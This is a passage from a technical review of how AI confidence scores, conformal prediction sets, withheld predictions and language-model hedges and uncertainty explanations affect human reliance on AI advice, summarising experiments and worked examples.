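where the log-odds are those of the answer that the advice favours. The number α stretches the scores, and β adds the same amount of confidence to all of them. With a β of 1, for example, no score would ever be below 73 per cent. The best β was large, so the displayed confidence jumped as soon as the advice favoured one answer at all. Near-even predictions disappeared from the screen.

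In a test with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for art and 1.7 points higher for cities when confidence was exaggerated. The improvement was statistically significant across the British and American participants combined.

These results seem to contradict the city-photograph experiments, where overconfidence did harm. The likely reason is that the advice about art was much better than people's own judgment. It was right 90 per cent of the time, while people alone were right 64 per cent of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. In the photograph experiments, the model was only 5 points more accurate than people. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the benefit of exaggerating confidence fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85 per cent accurate to 0.7 when it was 75 per cent accurate.

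The stated accuracy of the advice may also have affected the results. When the researchers first collected data, they told participants that the advice was about 80 per cent accurate. If they repeated that figure in the later tests, they understated the accuracy of the art advice by 10 points, and exaggerating the confidence scores partly made up for this.

Accurate scores are the better default. An exaggerated score helps people who trust good advice too little, but it misleads an expert who has information that the model lacks, and both may use the same system. It is also useless when one kind of mistake is worse than another, since a doctor who treats patients above a 10 per cent risk needs the real risk. The case for adjusting scores is that people can misread accurate ones, but designers can explain the number better, for example as a count out of ten, without making it false. Vodrahalli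 and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it is not currently suitable for practical use.

### Learning what a score means

Exaggeration may also stop working once people have seen enough results. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and learned the truth after each judgment. With an overconfident AI, 55 per cent of judgments were correct in the first ten trials and 87 per cent in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, the figure rose from 62 to 88 per cent.

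The researchers described people's beliefs with an equation much like the one for exaggerating confidence:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is a person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. Both change after each trial in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. When the AI states a confidence of 50 per cent, the second term is zero, so the person's response depends entirely on their baseline trust.

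At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, which means people treated a stated 50 per cent as about 65 per cent, but a stated 80 per cent as only about 83 per cent. They gave too much credit especially to near-even predictions. By the end, people had learned in the right direction with both AIs. Those with the underconfident AI treated a stated 50 per cent as about 92 per cent, and those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13 per cent.

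When the AI was more often right at low confidence than at high, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. People can apparently correct for scores that are too high or too low more easily than for scores that are higher when the AI is less likely to be right.

The conditions in the experiment with dots were unusually favourable for learning. Feedback was immediate, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that somebody who knew the pattern could tell which were which 97 per cent of the time. Participants also had no opinion to defend, because the dots gave no clue to the answer. In the city-photograph experiment, people had feedback on only ten photographs. A doctor may not learn for months, if ever, whether a prediction was right.

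### The model's confidence changes the person's

A miscalibrated score can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In the income experiment in *As Confidence Aligns*, people's self-confidence moved towards the model's confidence, with no detectable difference between those who used the model as an adviser, those who worked with it as an equal and those who only watched it decide.

Before participants saw the model, the more accurate ones were slightly more confident (correlation 0.17). In the next two rounds, the correlations fell to 0.06 and 0.03, and the relationship was no longer detectable. Participants' confidence had therefore become a poorer guide to when they should keep their own answer. Among those who got feedback after every profile, confidence in the last round was no longer significantly closer to the model's than it had been at the start.

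The effect was larger for joint decisions. When the model acted as an adviser, people's average confidence differed from the model's by 7.9 points for their first answers and 3.0 points for their final answers.

This complicates the case for exaggerated scores, because Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people respond to advice in the same way throughout. If exaggerated scores gradually make people surer of their own answers, people may become less willing to switch, which would undo some of the intended effect. Scores that are too low might have the opposite effect. The income experiment didn't include miscalibrated scores, so this remains a prediction.

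*As Confidence Aligns* suggests pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI. That would help their self-assessment, but it would also make good predictions look doubtful. *Are You Really Sure?* instead tested correcting people's own confidence directly, and found that this improved joint performance and made reliance on the AI more rational in some respects. Correcting people's confidence also leaves the model's scores accurate.

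### Track records and repeated use

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that stated confidence affects whether people believe a prediction, but that the accuracy they have observed has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. This protects people against a model that is always overconfident. But a good overall record is little evidence that any one near-even prediction is right, and it may lead people to accept predictions they should doubt.

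Stating an AI's track record may have little effect on its own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, but they solved only 49.8 per cent of the reasoning puzzles correctly after seeing its answers. They would have done much better by copying every answer if the AI was as accurate on these puzzles as it had been before.

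*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) studied how people used an algorithm's advice over a longer period. In the experiment, 609 people running an imaginary bread shop decided how many loaves to order each day. Most received the algorithm's advice for 30 rounds. Daily demand varied either between 450 and 550 loaves or between 50 and 950. The advice was close to the best possible order in the long run, but when demand varied widely, it often looked wrong the next day.

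People facing highly variable demand adopted the algorithm's advice in 48 per cent of rounds, compared with 38 per cent for people facing steady demand, yet they trusted the algorithm less (3.8 against 4.8 out of 7). Their use of it also declined. The paper's estimates imply that they followed the advice about 27 percentage points more often than the others in the first round with advice, but about 5 points less often in the last. Following it throughout would have raised their profits by about 27 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

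One group could see the algorithm's total profit next to their own. When demand was variable, they rated their trust at 4.5, compared with 3.5 for people who got the advice without this comparison or any explanation. They also adopted the advice slightly more often, but the difference was not significant across both levels of demand together. A running total is a fairer test of the advice than yesterday's result, because even the best advice often looks wrong when outcomes vary this much.

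Showing a range can also prepare people for disappointing results. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Drivers' trust depended on how accurate they thought the estimates had been. Showing pessimistic and optimistic figures next to the average increased trust, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust by making errors more visible. A driver who earns less than the average but more than the pessimistic figure has less reason to think the tool was wrong.

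## Prediction sets: listing every answer that remains plausible

A range can show uncertainty about a number, such as a driver's earnings. When the answer is a class, a prediction set can show uncertainty by listing every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction methods build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the classifier's own scores are badly calibrated. In one trial, people given these sets made more accurate decisions than people given fixed lists of three answers, but the sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a two-class task, a near-even prediction usually produces a set with both answers, which amounts to no recommendation.

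### From scores to sets

The common version, split conformal prediction, uses held-out cases with known outcomes. For each one, developers calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. Suppose they have 99 such cases and want sets that contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. If it is 0.70, the set for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30:

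| Probability of yes and no | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 92% and 8% | Yes |
| 71% and 29% | Yes |
| 69% and 31% | Yes, no |
| 55% and 45% | Yes, no |

The method works because the new case's error score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 scores, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99. The score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right answer. In general, with n held-out cases and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets will be larger.

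*Careful Judge* (2026) uses such sets to divide cases between the model and a person. If the set has one answer, the model decides, and if it has every possible answer, the case goes to the person.

The table also shows that a set hides differences in confidence. Predictions of 55 and 69 per cent look the same, as do predictions of 71 and 92 per cent. With a very accurate classifier, a near-even prediction can produce an empty set. If the classifier is right on at least 90 of the 99 cases, the threshold is below 0.50, so neither class in a 50/50 prediction qualifies. Developers need to decide in advance what to show people when a set is empty, because an empty set, like a full one, means that the classifier can't separate the two classes.

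### What the 90 per cent covers

The 90 per cent is an average over all cases and over all the held-out samples that developers might have drawn. With only 99 held-out cases, a particular system's long-run rate will typically differ from the target by about 3 percentage points.

The 90 per cent figure is an average across cases, so the chance that a particular set contains the right answer can be higher or lower. Suppose that 40 of 100 new cases get both answers. Those 40 sets can't be wrong, so all ten expected misses must be among the 60 one-answer sets. That makes the one-answer sets right only 83 per cent of the time. A label of "90 per cent" therefore understates the chance that a two-answer set contains the right answer, and overstates it for one-answer sets, the only ones that recommend an answer.

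Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual case without assumptions about the data. Developers can guarantee it separately for groups such as men and women, but that takes more data.

Showing people prediction sets can also make outcomes less equal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reported preregistered trials in which sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Making the sets contain the correct answer equally often in every group widened the gap, because groups that are harder to classify then need larger sets, which help people less. The researchers recommend equalising the size of the sets instead.

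### Sets against fixed lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named everyday objects in photographs that they saw for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in Reddit comments, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. The tasks had 10 or 20 possible answers. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants saw that rate.

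People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with lists of three in all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for people with lists of three. The improvement ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations across tasks. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

The improvement may have come from something other than people noticing the model's uncertainty and allowing for it. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so they contained fewer wrong options. Neither display ranked the answers, so people could identify the model's first choice from a one-answer set but not from a list of three. No group saw the first choice with a percentage, so the trial can't show whether a set is better than a confidence score.

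People were less accurate when sets were larger, but those cases were evidently harder for everyone, since people without help also did worse on them. People with conformal sets gained most over the other groups when the set had only one answer. Similarly, the confidence scores in the census experiment mainly made people follow confident predictions more often.

In another test on the Reddit comments, Cresswell and colleagues used the same model but increased the average set size from 2.49 answers to 2.77. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent with the larger sets and 59.1 per cent with the smaller ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People did about equally well in both versions when the sets were the same size, so any loss in accuracy probably came from having fewer one-answer sets.

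Participants chose an answer from the conformal set in 95, 92 and 99 per cent of cases in the three tasks, close to the stated rates of 94, 92 and 98 per cent. With lists of three, they chose from the list slightly more often than the stated rate. The researchers suggest that conformal sets may better communicate when to trust them. But a close match between the two averages isn't evidence of appropriate reliance. Someone who chose an answer outside the set in a random 8 per cent of cases would match a 92 per cent guarantee, yet 92 per cent of the sets they rejected would contain the right answer. Appropriate reliance means rejecting a set only when you have strong evidence of your own against every answer in it.

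Participants also often underrelied on the model's first choice, which they couldn't always identify. The model alone was right on 67.2 per cent of the Reddit comments, 8 points more than people who were shown its conformal sets. It also did better than them on the names, but not on the photographs.

### Sets against percentages

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made the comparison missing from the trial with lists of three. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from a very large number of labels. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's first choice with a percentage, its ten most likely labels with percentages, or a conformal set with a 95 per cent target.

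On ordinary photographs, where the percentages were well calibrated, people shown sets were no more accurate than people shown percentages, and in some comparisons they were less accurate. On photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, sets gave people some advantage, especially small sets. The guarantee did not formally apply to these photographs because they differed from the held-out ones. The sets still contained the right label at a good rate, but they became much larger.

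Sets can be too large to be useful even for ordinary pictures. More than half of the 25,000 test photographs had sets of at most one label, but about one in 20 had sets of more than 100. Asked what they would pay for the display they had used, participants gave similar amounts for all displays and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

For a two-class prediction, an accurate percentage is more informative than a set, because anyone who knows the threshold can work out the set from the percentage but not the other way round. A set is more useful when the percentages are unreliable or there are too many answers for people to consider them all.

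### What to do with a set

A person who knows how bad each mistake would be can use a calibrated probability to work out which action has the lowest expected loss. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way for the same person to use a prediction set is "underdefined", because the set doesn't indicate which of its answers are more likely.

Suppose three diagnoses, A, B and C, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before any prediction, and a set with a 95 per cent guarantee contains B and C. A doctor who splits the 95 per cent between B and C in proportion to their original probabilities will give B 63 per cent, C 32 per cent and A the remaining 5 per cent. One who treats the set as a list of equally good options will give B and C 50 per cent each and A none. Neither method is generally right, because the classifier may have had good evidence for C. A doctor with records of how often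 each diagnosis was correct when this set appeared could do better, but few people have such records. Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid sets, since people may not use probabilities ideally either.

One reply is to simulate different users. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, and a person who picks from the set at random. Longer sets don't reduce the expert's accuracy, but the random guesser will choose correctly only half the time from a two-answer set that contains the right answer.

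Another reply is to change the goal from the lowest expected cost to protection against bad outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for one version of this goal, people should choose the action whose worst result is least bad, considering only the answers in the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this ignores disasters outside the set. They derive the highest expected loss that an action can have if the guarantee holds:

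highest expected loss = worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The second term counts only if the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside it. Suppose that treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 20, and other outcomes have no loss. The set contains only "healthy", and α is 10 per cent. The highest expected loss is 0 + 0.1 × 20, or 2, for not treating and 1 for treating, so the doctor should treat. The rule that ignores answers outside the set would recommend not treating.

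If the set contains both answers, both rules recommend treating, because the worst result of treating is 1 and the worst result of not treating is 20. So a set that favors neither answer can still lead to a clear decision when one mistake is much worse than the other. But when the two mistakes are equally bad, the worst results are equal, and neither rule helps a person choose.

This calculation assumes that the guarantee holds for each case, which Wang and Dobriban acknowledge is generally impossible. In the earlier example, one-answer sets were wrong 17 per cent of the time instead of 10. If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the formula's loss for not treating is 0.9 when α is 10 per cent and 1.5 when it is 17, which reverses the decision. Wang and Dobriban designed their own method to reduce such losses while keeping only the average guarantee. It led to fewer critical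 mistakes on medical data, but they did not test it on people. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines what guarantee would justify acting on the worst case when the action affects the outcome, as when a doctor chooses between treatments.

### Making people choose from the set

A designer can also require people to choose from the set, which avoids the question of how far they should trust it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted pictures into 16 categories. People alone were right 76 per cent of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8 per cent of the time. Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also select "Other" and then any category outside it.

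People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at all useful targets. Choosing outside the set helps only if the set lacks the right answer and the person finds it among the remaining categories. Participants evidently lost more accuracy by rejecting sets that contained the right answer than they gained by rejecting sets that didn't. Requiring people to choose from the set prevents this kind of underreliance, but it forces overreliance whenever the right answer is missing.

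In a two-class task, the restriction means that the classifier decides every one-answer case and the person alone decides the near-even ones. In the earlier example, the classifier would be right on 50 of the 60 one-answer cases. If the classifier is right on 60 per cent of the other 40 cases and the person on 65 per cent, the restricted person will get 76 cases right in total, compared with 74 for the classifier alone. If the person is right on only 55 per cent of the near-even cases, the restricted person's total falls to 72, and copying the classifier would be better.

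In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a series of decisions. In their game, 1,600 people fought a forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out, and the system blocked the squares that an AI agent rated well below the best one. The sets of allowed squares were not conformal and had no guarantee. At the best setting, people scored about 30 per cent better than people without help and 2.3 per cent better than the agent alone. The smaller gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same results to pick the best of 45 settings.

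### Withholding doubtful predictions

Some systems show nothing when a prediction is doubtful. Researchers usually evaluate this approach in simulations, which assume that people will then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered study of 259 clinicians.

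The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients who were severely short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and the AI gave a separate score for each. After three cases without AI, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all the scores for six more cases, or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful:

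| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the predictions led to overreliance, and clinicians both gave more unnecessary treatment and left more real conditions untreated. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left significantly more real conditions untreated than they had without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the conditions for which they could see a score.

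Missed conditions increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably. All the clinicians judged the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may explain some of the differences.

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' known diagnoses, not low confidence. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with enough right ones to make up about 11 per cent of the total. A real system can't do this. If it withheld near-even predictions instead, about half of them would be right, leaving less overreliance to prevent.

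Withholding a near-even prediction can also remove a good reason to act. A clinician who sees a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia would normally give antibiotics, but may do nothing if the model defers without showing that figure.

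## Language models that explain why they are unsure

A percentage or a prediction set shows that a model is unsure, but not why. A language model can also explain the reason, for example by pointing to two pieces of evidence that conflict. In the main experiment on such explanations, people used uncertain verdicts less often than certain ones, but giving reasons for the uncertainty made no detectable difference. Hedged wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." also makes people accept fewer answers. It can improve their decisions if they can check the answer, or if the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers.

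### Five ways to express uncertainty

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Developers can use these probabilities to measure how uncertain a verdict is. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, had models decide whether two passages of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or were neutral. They measured the uncertainty as the entropy of the three probabilities:

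entropy = −(sum over answers of P × log P)

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. With three possible answers and natural logarithms, its maximum is 1.10. It is 0.39 for probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and 1.08 for 40, 35 and 25 per cent.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that number like any other text, so it may not match the probabilities that produced the verdict. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which models stated 94 per cent confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

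Models can also hedge in words. According to research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), hedges don't reliably track a model's certainty and may not mean what readers expect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". All the published figures are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little.

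A fourth method marks uncertainty on individual words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, calculated it like this:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log-probability of its tokens)

If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 40 per cent. This partly measures uncertainty about wording. A model may split probability between "illness" and "disease" without being uncertain about the claim, or complete a false sentence with highly probable words. Villavicencio and colleagues also tested marks on relations between claims. For these, the model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, then stated its uncertainty about each.

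The fifth method is a written account of the conflicting evidence. Sun and colleagues developed a version called CLUE, which first finds pairs of phrases, in the claim and the evidence, that the model connects strongly when it reaches its verdict. It identifies them using attention weights, which set how much the model draws on one token when processing another. A language model then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the original model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty.

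### Do the written reasons match the computation?

A model's explanation of its verdict is more generated text, and it may not describe what produced the verdict's probabilities. Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations do so by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the claims and evidence. They measured how much each inserted word changed the entropy and recorded whether the explanation mentioned the word. A faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

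When the researchers simply asked models to explain their uncertainty, more influential words were slightly less likely to appear in the explanation. The correlation was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE the correlations were slightly positive, but the highest was 0.10, which accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation. The test is narrow, since an explanation could identify the right conflict and leave out an influential adjective. But CLUE's explanations also mentioned at most 44 per cent of the phrase pairs given to the model.

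Readers' preferences are a weak check on these explanations. Twelve people ranked three explanations of each verdict, two from versions of CLUE and one from ordinary prompting. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected from random ranking, though Sun and colleagues present this as a clear preference. For helpfulness, the figure was a little better, at 73 per cent.

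### Explained uncertainty in fact-checking

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes an experiment on how people use these explanations, which also appears as a separate paper, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026). The 208 participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, such as "A scone can equal a third of one's recommended daily calories", they saw a language model's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage. They could also open the two pieces of evidence behind the verdict. They then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

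In an earlier version of the task, participants judged the claims themselves. They concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first saw a CLUE explanation of the model's certainty, lightly edited for consistency. The second saw an explanation of why the model labeled the claim true or false. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

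| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used verdicts with high certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Used verdicts with low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Confidence in decision, high certainty (1–7) | 5.87 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| Confidence in decision, low certainty (1–7) | 5.68 | 5.52 | 5.68 |

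Across all three groups, participants used 62.6 per cent of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty. They were also more confident in their own decisions when the model's certainty was high. The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance or confidence. The gap in use between high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts was smallest in the group that saw the uncertainty explained (12 percentage points, compared with 21 with no explanation), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

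Participants seemed to give less weight to low-certainty verdicts, but the claims themselves may explain part of the gap. Each claim always had the same percentage, so the high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were about different claims, four in each group. One high-certainty verdict, for example, was that no satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas, which many people would have believed anyway.

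The experiment can't show whether this discounting was appropriate. The researchers chose two right and two wrong verdicts at each level of certainty, so the percentage carried no information about which verdicts were right. Participants also faced no penalty for doing more research, so they lost nothing by rejecting a right verdict.

It is also unclear how doubtful the low-certainty verdicts were. The researchers based the certainty percentage on the entropy of three possible answers. The most probable of three answers always has a probability of at least 33 per cent, so a certainty of 31 per cent cannot be the verdict's probability. If the researchers converted entropy in the usual way, by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from one, a certainty of 31 per cent could correspond to a probability anywhere from about 50 to 74 per cent. But the instructions described a certainty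 of 1 per cent as very low confidence that the verdict was right. Read that way, a verdict of "false" with 31 per cent certainty would mean that the claim was probably true.

### Reasons that do not explain the percentage

Some of the explanations could not have helped anyone understand the model's uncertainty. For example, the model was 35 per cent certain that a claim about scones was true, but its explanation listed three reasons that supposedly increased its certainty and none for its doubt. One of the three was that an average scone has a fifth of a woman's recommended daily calories.

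Another claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. One piece of evidence began with a denial that a professor had said this. The model's explanation quoted the denial as a reason to think the claim false, then quoted part of the same sentence, without its "No", as a reason to be less certain. One participant described some of the explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

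Access to the evidence may also have made the type of explanation less important. Participants said they used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions and the certainty score in 31 per cent. All but three opened at least one document. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the other two groups, so some people apparently used the explanations instead of reading every document.

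Participants accepted 50 per cent of verdicts when they said they had used the evidence, and 64 per cent otherwise. They were also slightly more confident in their decisions when they reported using it. These associations may not be causal, because people may have turned to the evidence when they already doubted a verdict.

### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters where a display marks uncertainty. They asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and showed them answers written in advance by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with scores for the main claim and each argument, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the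 web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking uncertain words in red raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so people did not become more selective. The researchers suggest that the marks reassure people, because when only a few words are red, the rest may look reliable. Words with low uncertainty can still form a false statement. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

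Marking uncertainty on the arguments did not change how often people agreed with the model, but people who saw the marks checked its answers less. They clicked links on 32 per cent of questions and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people who saw no uncertainty. Some apparently treated the diagram itself as a check, although its scores came from the same model as the answer.

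The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed or checked. Marks on arguments lowered confidence further. Lower confidence was somewhat reasonable, since participants were right only about two-thirds of the time. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and checking less did not detectably lower it. The questions were hard enough that many people who searched still got them wrong.

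These results don't isolate the effect of where the marks appeared, because the three displays also differed in how the model produced the scores and in whether people saw a bar, a diagram or coloured text. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method and format. They deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, so better-calibrated scores might have led to different behaviour.

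### "I'm not sure, but..."

The medical questions followed the design of an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), in which 404 people answered eight questions. Some had no AI. The others saw answers from a search engine with a built-in language model, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. One group saw phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The table shows how often people's final answers were correct:

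| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "There is uncertainty, but..." | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised overall accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant, but the smaller changes with impersonal hedges were not. People without AI were right 74.2 per cent of the time, so the first-person hedges removed most of the loss in accuracy from using an AI that was no better than a coin flip.

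The random hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, but they may have improved accuracy by prompting people to check for themselves. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet on 34 per cent of the questions with a hedged answer and 23 per cent of the others. They also caught 44 per cent of the mistakes in answers without a hedge, compared with 33 per cent for people who never saw hedges, so occasional hedges may have made them more careful in general.

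The benefit of hedging depends on how often the hedged answers are right. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, when the AI was wrong, people were correct 15 points more often on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. When the AI was right, they were correct 12 points less often on hedged answers. By these figures, an impersonal hedge improves people's accuracy only if the AI's answer has less than about a 57 per cent chance of being right. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 70 per cent. These rough estimates support hedging near-even predictions, but not hedging every answer as a precaution.

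People who saw frequent first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, although they did not rate it as less competent or honest.

### Selective, or merely less willing?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* states that hedges in the 2024 study reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but this overlooks the 9-point gain in accuracy with first-person hedges. Its own experiment is still a useful test of whether hedging makes people selective. The 210 participants read recordings of a person telling an AI which puzzle pieces to place, then decided whether to accept the AI's latest move or question it. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36 per cent of the time.

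One group saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague. A second also saw an accurate description of the piece it had chosen. Two more groups saw the description and, on some moves, a hedge. For one of these groups, the researchers put hedges only on wrong moves, covering about half of them. For the other, they put hedges on moves where the AI's own probabilities for the pieces had high entropy. A fifth group saw the original messages and the board itself. The last column of the table counts accepting a right move and questioning a wrong one as good decisions, and weights them by how often the AI was right:

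| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, people became much more selective about which moves they accepted and did about as well as people who could see the board. No real system could place hedges this way, because that would require identifying which of its own answers were wrong. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty made people accept fewer moves overall, with a larger drop for right moves than for wrong ones.

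The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes, so the hedges gave people almost no help in finding errors. Of the 42 moves hedged because the AI was uncertain, 29 (69 per cent) were wrong, compared with 64 per cent of all moves. The hedges did affect what people accepted. When the 13 correct moves in this group carried a hedge, people accepted them 49 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for people who saw the same moves without one.

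Further tests of three OpenAI models help explain this. When instructions became vaguer, the models made more mistakes and their entropy rose, as it should. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, errors also rose sharply, but entropy hardly changed. The models often moved most of their probability from the right piece to a look-alike and stayed nearly as confident. Hedging based on entropy would miss many of these mistakes.

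The plain description of the chosen piece reduced people's acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly changed their acceptance of right ones. It gave them something to compare with the instructions, which a hedge did not.

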